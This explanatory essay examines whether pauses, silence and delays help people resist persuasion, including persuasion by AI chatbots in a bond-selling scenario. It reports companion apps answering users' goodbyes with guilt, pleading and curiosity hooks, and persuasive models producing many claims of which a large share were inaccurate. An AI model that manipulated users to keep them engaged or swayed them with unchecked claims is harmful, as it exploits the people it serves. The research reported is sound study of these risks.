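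Negotiators who used silence showed signs of a more deliberative mindset and were less likely to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Telling people to use silence worked better than telling them to solve problems. These findings offer some support for premise 3, that pauses lead people to think, because a few seconds without new information seem to have been enough. The instruction itself may have helped, though, by prompting people to look for something worth thinking about.

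The findings are less encouraging about whether silence protects people. Silence increased the total value that the two sides shared, but Curhan and colleagues found no link between silence and how they divided it. Avoiding a loss to a manipulator is a different problem from finding a deal that suits everyone. Silence also didn't help candidates when the researchers emphasised the recruiter's higher status, and those candidates felt worse about the negotiation. Marta, who thinks she is talking to something that knows far more about finance than she does, may be in a similar position.

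Curhan speculates that silence would be less awkward if people first asked for a moment to think, but his team didn't test this. Typing should remove some of the awkwardness anyway. Marta can leave the chatbot's question unanswered while she makes a cup of tea, and she has no reason to worry about looking weak.

Fast speech creates a different kind of pressure by leaving listeners less time to think of objections. Smith and Shaffer reported in 1991 that speeding up a message made students less inclined to disagree with a position they opposed. But it also made the message less convincing to students who already favoured its position, apparently because they had less time to think of supporting reasons. Petty, Wells and Brock found that distraction has much the same two-sided effect. Speaking fast therefore helps a persuader mainly when listeners would otherwise have objected. Readers can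 slow down or scroll back, so speed probably matters more on the telephone than in a text chat.

### Dialogue against a single message

If conversation itself pulls people towards agreement, a chatbot should be more persuasive in a dialogue than in a single written message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), as part of three experiments on almost 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking for two to ten turns with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Some participants instead read a 200-word message that the same model had written.

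Conversations with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) more than its written message did. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10, so a message alone had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

Something other than momentum could also explain the remaining three points. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so people spent longer on the subject and met more arguments than fit in 200 words. The chatbot could also answer their particular doubts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. Instructing the chatbot to rely on facts and evidence worked better than any of the psychological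 techniques they tried.

A large number of claims may have the same effect in writing as speed has in speech. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, or about one every twenty seconds in a conversation of average length. Under that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hardly anyone could check claims at that rate, and people who didn't try may have taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, as the students in Petty's study did with the number of arguments about a distant university.

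Or perhaps people weighed the facts and found them convincing. Falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded them, because explicitly telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. In either case, time alone would be of limited use to someone who has just read two dozen claims and can't check them.

Other researchers have found little or no advantage for dialogue. Argyle and colleagues (2025) report that four kinds of AI persuasion all changed attitudes, but that interaction was not much more persuasive than one generic message. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment. In one version, participants had to exchange six turns with a bot that argued back. In another, the bot asked reflective questions, as in motivational interviewing, which therapists use to help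 people find their own reasons to change.

The studies may disagree partly because of their sample sizes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their result contrasts with those of smaller studies, which could easily miss a difference of three points. How the bots tried to persuade people may matter too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out a person's own experiences, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. If dialogue works mainly by delivering more information, a bot that spends its turns asking questions loses that advantage.

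A comparison with human persuaders also makes social pressure look less important. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than skilled people in typed conversation, and it includes a test against elite debaters, four of them world champions. Debaters are presumably at least as good as chatbots at making a listener feel obliged to reply, but they can't produce facts as quickly.

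Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' research could have stopped after two turns and still received their fee, but they averaged seven, perhaps because they enjoyed arguing about politics. Companies that earn money from conversations have a reason to keep people talking whether or not they enjoy it.

### Appeals to users who try to leave

Anyone who wants to think something over away from a chatbot first has to leave the conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when users try to leave companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Some users say goodbye instead of just closing the app, which signals to the app that they are about to leave. Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other datasets.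 The share was higher in longer conversations.

De Freitas and colleagues used GPT-4o to play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each of six popular chatbot apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye contained what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none. The most common manipulative reply suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others pleaded that the chatbot needed the user, demanded an answer or hinted at something the user would miss. The researchers call this a dark pattern, a design feature that steers users against their own interests.

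To test whether such replies work, researchers had 1,161 Americans talk to a companion chatbot named Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral goodbye or with one of five lines based on the real apps. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
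| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 |
| Describes grabbing the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 |

All five lines kept people longer. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to fourteenfold. It sounds so large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost nothing. The most effective line gained Jessie about 80 seconds and three or four messages of around five words each.

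The promise of "one more thing" kept people talking by making them curious, while the pushier lines made some people angry enough to write back. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied. In three quarters of these, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they replied politely. One person offered to talk again after eight in the evening, although Jessie had just described grabbing them by the arm.

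This is good evidence that people feel they owe even a chatbot a reply. But the situation was artificial, because the researchers decided when participants should say goodbye and asked them to wait for Jessie's response, so they had not chosen to leave. Staying another minute also takes little effort, and someone who does so will not necessarily agree to buy a bond.

If momentum builds up during a conversation, the same line should work better after a long chat than after a short one. De Freitas and colleagues tested this with another 1,160 people, who talked to the chatbot for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The "one more thing" line was about equally effective in both groups. But that line appeals to curiosity, which doesn't need much of a relationship. Guilt might matter more after months with a companion, and ten extra minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor test of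 that. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, argue that small nudges from a chatbot can build up over many turns, but their study doesn't test this because its 34 participants compared single replies.

Those participants easily spotted blatant tactics, such as a chatbot claiming authority it didn't have, but often missed flattery and politeness or accepted them as normal chatbot behaviour. Even when people notice a tactic, it may not put them off. In a last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange that ended with one of Jessie's lines. People rated all five lines as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The plea that Jessie existed only for the user made them much more inclined to stop using the app, with an average of 70 on a 100-point scale, but "one more thing" averaged 43, close to the neutral goodbye's 46. A company that judged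 its farewells by how long users stay and how many later quit would have good reason to keep "one more thing".

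## Does more time for thought produce better decisions?

Suppose Marta ignores the countdown, closes the chat and spends the evening thinking about the bond. Premise 2 is that this extra thought will improve her decision.

People generally make fewer mistakes when they take longer. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* describes a trade-off between speed and accuracy in humans, monkeys, rodents and insects, and almost every kind of decision. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, people took an average of 2.27 seconds per choice and were right 67.4% of the time. Slower people tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.57). But the standard model of this trade-off also implies that longer thought can make some decisions worse.

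### Weighing evidence until there is enough

The drift-diffusion model treats a choice between two options as a running score. Each moment of thought brings some evidence, which raises the score if it favours the correct option and lowers it if it favours the wrong one. The person chooses the correct option when the score reaches a threshold of +a, or the wrong one when it reaches −a. A cautious person sets a larger value of a and so waits for more evidence. On average the score moves towards the correct option at a rate v, called the drift, while random noise of size s pushes it up and down.

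Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give formulas for how often such a person is right and how long she takes. If she starts at zero, leaning neither way, they reduce to:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−2av/s²))

Mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and −1 for large negative ones. Accuracy depends on the threshold multiplied by the drift, so a more cautious, higher threshold helps only if the evidence is informative. The table uses s = 1 and arbitrary units of time.

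| Evidence | Threshold a | Correct decisions | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (v = 1) | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Sound (v = 1) | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Sound (v = 1) | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |
| Worthless (v = 0) | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Worthless (v = 0) | 2 | 50% | 4.00 |
| Misleading (v = −0.5) | 1 | 27% | 0.92 |
| Misleading (v = −0.5) | 2 | 12% | 3.05 |

With sound evidence, each doubling of the threshold adds less accuracy and takes more time than the one before. The first adds 15 percentage points of accuracy and takes about half a unit of time, and the second adds 10 points and takes more than one unit.

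Whether the extra accuracy is worth the time depends on what else the person has to decide. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) measures performance by the number of correct decisions per unit of time, which usually peaks at a moderate threshold. If people with sound evidence have to wait one unit between decisions, they make 0.59 correct decisions per unit of time at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.34 at a threshold of 2. Someone sorting hundreds of emails may therefore do best by deciding fairly quickly. Marta has one decision to make, with £20,000 tied up for five years, so she loses little by taking her time.

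In the last two rows, a manipulator supplies most of the evidence, so on average it points to the wrong option. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 lowers accuracy from 27% to 12%. The more careful person thinks for over three times as long and is wrong more often, because the extra evidence she weighs is misleading too. The hastier person does better only because noise sometimes pushes her score to the right answer before the drift carries it to the wrong one. These figures illustrate why thinking longer about misleading evidence can do harm, but they don't measure what happens to victims of fraud.

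The result also holds when people must answer at a set time. *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014) distinguishes this case, in which people pick whichever option is ahead, from one in which they decide when they are ready. With a drift of −0.5, the correct option would be ahead 31% of the time after one unit of time and 16% after four.

A bad first impression is less serious than bad evidence, because longer thought can nearly cancel it. Suppose someone starts with a score of −0.5, leaning towards the wrong option, but then receives sound evidence (v = 1). Srivastava and colleagues' formula for uneven starts gives her a 64% chance of being right with a threshold of 1 and a 95% chance with a threshold of 2, which takes longer to reach.

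The model was not built for decisions like Marta's. *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes that researchers typically apply it to very fast choices between two options, such as whether a screen shows more black or white pixels. The model also assumes that fresh evidence keeps arriving, but someone rereading the same message for the fifth time learns very little. In that case, more thought would help or harm less than the table suggests.

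### How people cope with a deadline

In the model, a person in a hurry can only lower her threshold. Real people can also change how they decide, so a deadline may harm their decisions less than the model predicts.

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), which became a well-known journal article in 1988, Payne, Bettman and Johnson first asked how much accuracy people would lose by using simpler rules. They simulated choices among up to eight options with up to eight features each. The most thorough rule multiplies each feature's value by its importance, adds up the results for each option and picks the highest total. The simpler rules leave some of this out. They counted the mental steps each rule needed, such as reading a number or comparing two, and scored accuracy from 0 for choosing at random to 100 for always picking the option the thorough rule would pick given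 enough time.

These are the scores when the choices could include options that were worse than another in every respect:

| Rule | Steps needed | No limit, one feature matters most | No limit, features matter about equally | 50-step limit, one feature matters most | 50-step limit, features matter about equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything | 160 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 28 |
| Add up features, ignoring importance | 85 | 67 | 89 | 55 | 72 |
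| Pick the best on the most important feature | 60 | 90 | 69 | 59 | 47 |
| Discard options that fail a cut-off, feature by feature | about 88 | 66 | 67 | 65 | 49 |

Without a time limit, a simple rule can do nearly as well as a thorough one with about half the work, but only if it suits the problem. Picking the best option on one feature works well when that feature matters far more than the others. When the features matter about equally, adding them up works better. Pachur (2022) gives similar advice, and also recommends equal weights when people don't know which features matter most. Ignoring importance becomes much riskier once the obviously bad options are gone, and its score falls from 89 to 41.

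Under a severe time limit, the thorough rule does worst because time runs out before every option has been examined. A hurried person who tries to weigh everything may therefore choose worse than one who looks quickly at all the options.

Payne and colleagues then had 16 students make 40 choices each among four gambles, with a chance to win up to $9.99. The computer hid the payoffs and probabilities in boxes that opened when the student moved the mouse over them, so it could record what each student looked at and for how long. Half of the choices had a 15-second limit. In pilot tests without a limit, students had taken about 50 seconds per choice.

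Under the limit, the students looked at each box for 0.49 seconds instead of 0.67. They opened 17 boxes per choice instead of 35, and spent slightly more of their time on the most likely outcome. They also seemed to compare the gambles one feature at a time slightly more often, as some of the simpler rules require, but this could be due to chance. Ten other students, who had 25 seconds, also sped up, but showed only weak signs of focusing on the most important information and no sign of changing their rule. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first work faster, then look at less, and change their rule only if they have to, though this order is a hypothesis because there were so few students.

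In the first half of the session, the 15-second limit cut the accuracy score from 63 to 33. In the second half, the students scored 63 with the limit and 61 without it. After about ten hurried choices, they had learned to decide about as well in 15 seconds as with unlimited time.

People don't always adapt so well. In *When time is money*, each moment spent deciding reduced what people could earn. Those whose goal was to choose accurately earned less, on average, than those whose goal was to save effort.

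Marta can't count on these adaptations. She is choosing a bond for the first time, so she resembles the students at the start of the session. More importantly, the gambles were random, and nobody had arranged them to exploit a simple rule. "Take the highest interest rate" is a sensible way to choose among insured accounts with instant access. A seller who knows that buyers use it can offer 8% and put the drawbacks in the bond's other terms. Weighing all the terms would protect her better, but only if she knew about the five-year lock-in.

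### A quick answer and then a second one

Many psychologists divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation. In the best-known version of this theory, intuition produces an answer first, and deliberation may then correct it. If so, a pause should help most on problems where the first answer is tempting but wrong.

To test whether more time improves decisions, researchers ask people to answer the same problem twice. People first give the answer that comes to mind, often under a deadline, and then see the problem again with as much time as they like. Researchers can then see whether people who end up right started out wrong, which they couldn't learn by comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one.

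Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, found that people often gave the correct answer immediately and with high confidence, even when a wrong one was tempting. In one kind of problem, people read that a group contained, say, 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and that a person picked from it was strong. "Strong" suggests a boxer, but the numbers make an engineer much more likely. In another kind, people judged whether a conclusion followed logically from two statements. For example, "Roses are flowers" is true, but it does not follow from "All flowers need water" and "Roses need water".

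It is hard to make sure that people's first answers are intuitive, so Bago and De Neys ran four experiments using different methods. In the first, they told 101 people to answer as fast as possible. In the second, 104 people had three seconds, roughly the time that another group needed just to read the problem and click on an answer. People in the third had to remember something else while they answered. The fourth combined the memory task with the deadline, and the results hardly varied across the four experiments.

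Other tasks have given similar results. *The Smart System 1* (2019) reports seven studies of a classic problem in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, but ten comes to mind first. These studies also cast doubt on the idea that good reasoners usually reach the right answer by correcting a wrong one. Voudouri, Bago and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning and cognitive control, fast and slow*, extended the method to simple tests of attention, such as naming the colour of the ink in which another colour's name is printed. Again, many correct final answers were not corrections of earlier mistakes. De Neys, in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, argues that theorists should stop assuming that intuition cannot produce some kinds of answer.

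The evidence on whether extra time improves reasoning is also mixed. Bago and De Neys describe an experiment by Evans and Curtis-Holmes in which people with two seconds to judge a logical argument made more mistakes than people with no time limit. But Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite work in which showing problems for less time did not make people more likely to accept a conclusion because it was believable, and other work in which more time may have made them more likely to do so.

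In the earlier two-answer experiments by Thompson and colleagues, people also spent little time rethinking when given a second chance to answer. They hardly ever changed their first answer, so those who were wrong mostly stayed wrong. If someone's first answer depends on what she already knows about probability or bonds, a pause may help her less than learning about them beforehand.

### Second thoughts about the news

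Headlines are a closer test than logic puzzles of whether thought protects people from a false message, because they can be written to mislead and, unlike the puzzles, don't contain all the facts needed to judge them.

For *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) recruited 1,012 Americans online to judge 16 headlines that had appeared on social media. Half were false. Half of the true headlines and half of the false ones suited Republicans, and the rest suited Democrats. Most participants judged each headline twice. The first time, they had seven seconds, the average reading time in a pilot study, and also had to remember the positions of five dots in a grid. The second time, they had no time limit and no dots to remember. The other participants judged each headline only once, in their own time.

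After reflection, people believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones as before. Under the usual interpretation of the statistical model, reflection cut the odds of accepting a false headline by about a third. For example, someone who at first accepted 30 false headlines in 100 would accept about 23 after reflection. The pattern was the same in a pilot study of 623 people that used politically neutral headlines.

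This is better evidence for premise 2 than the puzzles are, because each person was compared with herself and the improvement was on messages that were actually deceptive. But some of the improvement may have come from dropping the memory task. The participants also believed few of the false headlines to begin with, and people who readily believe such stories might respond differently.

People who had first judged neutral headlines in a hurry were worse at telling true from false on their second attempt than people who answered only once. The same happened with headlines that went against their politics, but not with headlines that matched them. Reflection therefore did not completely undo the effect of a hasty answer, which suggests that a pause may help more before people commit themselves than afterwards.

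### Correcting a first answer or defending it

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, is more pessimistic about reflection. He argues that people's beliefs about politically charged questions tie them to their social group, so they use their reasoning to defend those beliefs. On this view, people who reason well are better at finding fault with unwelcome evidence and finding excuses for welcome claims. If he is right, a pause could help people rationalise what they already wanted to believe.

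Kahan's evidence, as Bago and colleagues summarise it, comes largely from comparing people who differ in mathematical skill. Those who are good with numbers disagree more along party lines about climate change and gun control than those who are not. In one experiment, Kahan and colleagues varied whether the information people saw suited their politics, and this affected the judgments of people who were good with numbers more than those of other people.

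The first reply is that other comparisons of this kind had the opposite result. Philosophy Talk's *Does Thinking Help Stop Fake News?* calls the two sides Pessimists and Optimists, and cites Pennycook and Rand's study "Lazy, not biased" in support of the Optimists. In that study, more reflective people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, whichever party the headlines favoured. Neither set of comparisons settles what reflection does, because reflective or numerate people may also know more about politics or care more about it.

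Bago and colleagues varied how much the same people could reflect. Kahan's theory predicts that reflection will make people more likely to believe headlines that suit their politics and less likely to believe unwelcome ones, whether or not they are true. People did favour headlines that suited their politics, but by about the same amount before and after reflection (the estimated change was 0.004, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.17). If anything, time made people fairer to the other side. In an unplanned comparison, those in a hurry were less likely than those who took their time to accept true headlines that went against their politics. A later experiment by Sultan and colleagues, which used a deadline but no memory task, also found no clear effect of hurry on partisan bias.

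The evidence on headlines therefore favours correction. Kahan's theory could still hold for more detailed material. People who want to reject a table of crime statistics can use their skill with numbers to question the sample or the choice of years, but they can do little with a headline except decide that it sounds wrong. The theory also concerns beliefs people have held for years, and a few seconds of extra thought may be too little to show how they defend them.

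The drift-diffusion model gives one way to describe the disagreement. If a first answer or party loyalty affects only the starting point, enough sound evidence will overcome it, as in the example of the person who started at −0.5. If it also makes her look for supporting evidence and dismiss the rest, it changes the drift, and more thought will entrench her mistake. Results on headlines fit the first case, since politics biased people's answers but reflection still made those answers more accurate on average.

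Shopping may resemble Kahan's case more than judging headlines does, even though no political party is involved. Marta wants the bond to be sound because she wants the £1,600 a year, and an evening gives her enough time to think of reasons to believe it is. None of these experiments gave people a financial reason to believe something false.

### When premise 2 holds

Premise 2 is most likely to hold when the problem takes several steps, the first answer is tempting but wrong, and the person knows enough, or can find out enough, to notice the mistake. More time adds little when the answer is obvious at once or a simple rule suits the problem, and it can't replace knowledge the person doesn't have.

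Thinking about false headlines helped people in Bago and colleagues' experiment, even though such headlines are tainted evidence in the model's sense, probably because readers bring evidence of their own. They know something about politics and about what newspapers usually report, and this can outweigh a single false sentence. Thought is more dangerous when the manipulator has supplied most of what there is to think about, for example in a long conversation on a subject the person has never studied.

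Marta's correct choice is to turn the bond down. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chatbot's claims contribute −1 to the drift and her own knowledge contributes +0.5, for a total of −0.5. If she thinks carefully, with a threshold of 2, she turns the bond down only 12% of the time. Now suppose a bank employee calls and tells her about the commission, the lock-in and the missing deposit insurance, which adds +1 and brings the drift to +0.5. With the same threshold, she now turns the bond down 88% of the time. If she thought less carefully, with a threshold of 1, she would turn it down 73% of the time. Careful thought therefore helps her after the call, whereas without the call it made her more likely to buy.

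## What a delay does by itself

Premise 3 is that a pause produces thought. A delay by itself only gives people time to think. If Marta's chat freezes for three minutes, she may go back over the terms of the bond, or she may check the football scores.

Researchers can test whether a delay improves reasoning by making people wait without telling them anything new. Many experiments compare people who have to answer quickly with people who have to wait. If the second group does better, the wait may have helped, or the deadline may have made the first group worse while the wait did nothing. To separate these effects, researchers need a third group that answers at its own pace.

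### Waiting, explaining and training

One research team included such groups in two large online experiments with British residents. In the first, 1,748 people answered four trick questions, such as what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place, where the tempting answer is first. The researchers asked some people to think for at least 20 seconds before each answer and others to explain each answer in a sentence or more. As training before the test, another group answered three questions that invite a mistake, such as how many of each animal Moses took on the ark, read an explanation of the error, and wrote four sentences about what they had learned.

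People asked to wait scored only 0.05 standard deviations higher than people who just took the test, a difference that could easily be chance. Explaining raised scores by 0.47 standard deviations and training by 0.52. But nothing stopped the people asked to wait from answering early, and 45% of them did so at least once.

In the second experiment, with 3,667 people, the researchers closed this loophole by blocking answers for the first 10 or 20 seconds. The test had five reasoning problems, including the bat-and-ball problem.

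| Condition | Average correct answers out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Told to answer within 5 seconds | 1.5 |
| Told to answer within 10 seconds | 1.6 |
| No time limit and no wait | 2.2 |
| Forced to wait 10 seconds | 2.2 |
| Forced to wait 20 seconds | 2.3 |
| Paid 20p for each correct answer | 2.5 |
| Asked to explain each answer | 2.5 |
| Short training | 2.7 |
| Long training, as in the first experiment | 3.2 |

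Hurrying clearly made people do worse, but waiting didn't help, even though the screen also told them to consider their answer carefully. The long training added almost one correct answer in five (0.58 standard deviations). Explaining helped much less than in the first experiment (only 0.19 standard deviations), and the money had about the same effect.

Some people in the second experiment answered each question twice, first under the five-second limit and then after at least ten more seconds of thought. Their average rose from 1.6 to 2.1. People who answered once, at their own pace, scored 2.2, so the second answer only made up for the hurry of the first. Some of the improvement that Bago and colleagues found when people reconsidered headlines may have the same explanation. A pause can restore the thinking that a deadline prevented, but these results don't show that it makes people think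 more than they would have without a deadline.

These waits were very short, though. People who had to wait 10 seconds took a median of 20 seconds to answer, so the wait probably held back only the fastest. The researchers point out that longer delays might work better. Puzzles also contain everything needed to solve them, whereas Marta might remember after an hour that a colleague once lost money in something similar. The negotiators in Curhan and colleagues' research did show signs of deliberation after a few seconds of silence, but at least some of them had instructions to use silence.

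The better results for training and explaining may not carry over to manipulation either. The training taught people about reasoning errors just before testing them for such errors. Asking for reasons has had mixed effects in other research, and it can make decisions worse when people already want a particular answer. If the app asked Marta to explain her choice, she could write a fluent sentence about inflation eroding her savings.

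### Feelings that pass

A delay can also change a decision without making anyone think, if the decision depends on an emotion that fades. Economists have studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject very unequal offers, even though accepting would leave them with more money, and anger is a common explanation.

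In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students in Maastricht play for €10. Half of the responders answered the offer immediately and then filled in a questionnaire. The other half saw the offer, filled in the questionnaire, and answered about ten minutes later. Without the delay, nobody accepted an offer of €1 and 16% accepted €2. With the delay, 66% accepted €1 and 75% accepted €2. Acceptance of higher offers did not differ significantly.

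Each condition had only 42 responders, spread over all the possible offers, so these percentages come from small numbers of people. Grimm and Mengel still described the change as drastic in the version they published in 2011. In a 2013 paper, Neo and colleagues also found fewer rejections after a 15-minute delay.

The students filled in questionnaires during the wait. Some asked about things like their favourite colour, others resembled an intelligence test, and others asked for opinions on social justice. The type of questionnaire made no detectable difference to whether the students accepted the offer. This fits the idea that their anger simply cooled, since a student working through an intelligence test has little attention left for the offer. But the researchers didn't measure anger, and because the students were filling in forms rather than just waiting, distraction may have contributed.

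The effect of a full day's delay varies. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* describes a large internet experiment with a 24-hour delay. Some participants played for cash and others for tickets in a lottery with several large prizes, meant to resemble a high-stakes decision. The delay reduced rejections of unfair offers in the lottery version but had little effect on them in the cash version. This difference was especially large among people with lower cognitive ability. Perhaps those who turned down the cash were acting on a principle, which would still seem right to them the next day.

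In these experiments, the students who waited gave up less money, and people often take this as support for sleeping on a decision. But the delay also benefited proposers who made mean offers. A proposer who offered €2 and kept €8 could expect about €1.30 from responders who answered at once (16% of €8) and €6 from those who waited. Grimm and Mengel mention that public administrations often announce bad news on Friday afternoons, when nobody can react until Monday.

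Whether a delay protects a target of manipulation therefore depends on which feeling fades. Fraudsters who pose as police officers rely on alarm, and a victim who has to wait an hour may calm down enough to ring the real police. Marta's excitement about the bond, or her fear of missing it, may be weaker by the morning. But a delay can also reduce her irritation with a pushy seller, which helps protect her. Irritation may have faded in this way when students agreed to a volunteer's second request two days after the first. A manipulator who can send messages during the delay can also revive whichever feeling suits him.

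### How fast persuasion fades

Suppose Marta wakes up calm but still believes the bond is safe. Her belief doesn't depend on her mood, so there is no particular reason for it to disappear overnight. Research on how long persuasion lasts gives some idea of how much a delay could weaken her belief.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a follow-up in September 2026, which 2,782 people from its three experiments on political attitudes answered. A median of ten months had passed since their conversations. Among them, talking to an AI had originally moved attitudes by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, but by the follow-up the effect had fallen to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero.

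Most of the persuasion wore off, in other words, but this took months. The simplest assumption is that the effect loses the same fraction of its remaining size each day. If t is the time in months, the effect is then:

E(t) = 12.9 × exp(−kt)

Setting E(10) to 1.9 gives k = ln(12.9/1.9)/10, or about 0.19 per month. The half-life is ln(2)/k, about 3.6 months. The effect shrinks by about 0.6% in a day, which is less than a tenth of a point. The daily loss is still small after allowing for uncertainty in the later measurement. If the true effect after ten months was 0.4 points, the half-life would be 2 months and the daily loss 1.1%. If it was 3.3 points, the half-life would be 5.1 months and the daily loss 0.4%.

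However, two measurements can't show how the effect declined between them. It could have dropped quickly in the first week and then barely changed, in which case an overnight pause would be useful. Earlier follow-ups suggest this is possible. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people one month after conversations with GPT-4o about politics and found that roughly 40% of the effect remained. A half-life of 3.6 months would have left 83%. If the effect shrank at a constant rate over that month, it lost about 3% of what remained each day.

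Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found no such drop. Their chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed, and reduced belief in it by about a fifth. The reduction was about as large two months later. The topics and chatbots differed, so combining these results into one curve would be unwise. Perhaps people remember a flaw in a favourite theory better than two dozen facts about a government policy.

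None of these researchers asked people again the next morning, when an overnight pause would end, so the 0.6% is an illustration and could be far too low. If much of the loss in Hackenburg and colleagues' study happened in the first few hours, a night could remove a large share of the effect. An experiment could settle this quite cheaply by asking some people after an hour, others after a day and others after a week.

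The fading also overstates the effect of time alone, because during those ten months people presumably read the news, talked to friends and came across arguments for the other side. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, so they could have chosen how to analyse it after seeing the data, although they used the same statistical models as before. The study measured political opinions, and a belief about a particular bond might last longer because Marta is unlikely to hear it discussed on the radio.

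Attitudes are supposed to last longer when people have thought hard about the arguments. The AI sent long messages almost instantly, which may have given people less chance to object than the shorter, slower messages of human persuaders did. If so, the AI's influence should have faded faster. There was no sign of this, since the AI kept 14% of its original effect and the human persuaders kept 5%.

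People also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Someone who didn't notice a false claim when she read it has no obvious reason to notice it the next day, unless something else makes her check.

In one condition of the same research, the AI had to take about 92 seconds over each reply, as long as elite debaters had needed, and keep to about 50 words instead of almost 300. Its effect fell by 4.2 points and was then no larger than that of debaters who had been coached on how to beat it. The pauses may have given people time to think, but the number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion very well across all the conditions. The shorter messages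 may therefore explain most of the drop. The researchers didn't test long messages with slow replies, which would have shown what the waiting contributed.

### Acting on a chatbot's advice days later

Opinions about policy may be a poor guide to what people do with advice about their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about personal matters such as their health, and 75% of them later reported following its advice.

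According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, researchers asked participants right after a conversation with a chatbot whether they intended to follow its advice, and two weeks later whether they had. Most said they had, despite the time to reconsider. Even for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, 60% followed the advice.

This doesn't mean people stuck to the advice for two weeks. A participant who went for a run the same evening and one who rang a doctor on the thirteenth day would both have answered yes. The first hardly waited, and the trial did not stop anyone from acting immediately. The chatbot was also an ordinary adviser, and much of its advice may have been sensible. Following sensible advice after some thought is not a failure of deliberation. To find out what waiting does, researchers would have to make some people wait before acting and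 let others act whenever they liked.

Self-reports may exaggerate as well, since it is easy to tell a researcher that you took the advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed choices that affected what people were paid. Still, the trial by Luettgau and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people routinely drop a chatbot's suggestion once the conversation is over. They also found that following the advice didn't improve people's well-being, so people's willingness to act on it wasn't a sign that it had helped them much.

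If a decision is hard to reverse, when a person acts matters more than how fast their belief fades. Suppose Marta's faith in the bond would shrink to a seventh of its original strength in ten months, as the political attitudes did. If she buys it on the first evening, her money will be locked in a bond she hardly believes in for more than four of the five years.

### When a delay helps the persuader

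The delays discussed so far have, at worst, left beliefs unchanged. Three lines of research suggest that a delay can also make a message more persuasive.

The oldest evidence concerns the sleeper effect. People who learn that a message comes from an untrustworthy source usually discount it. Later, they may remember the message but no longer connect it with the source, and so find it more convincing than they did at first. Kumkale and Albarracín's (2004) meta-analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, found this increase when both the arguments and the reason to distrust them had made a strong impression at the start. The increase was larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned about the source after the message instead of before it.

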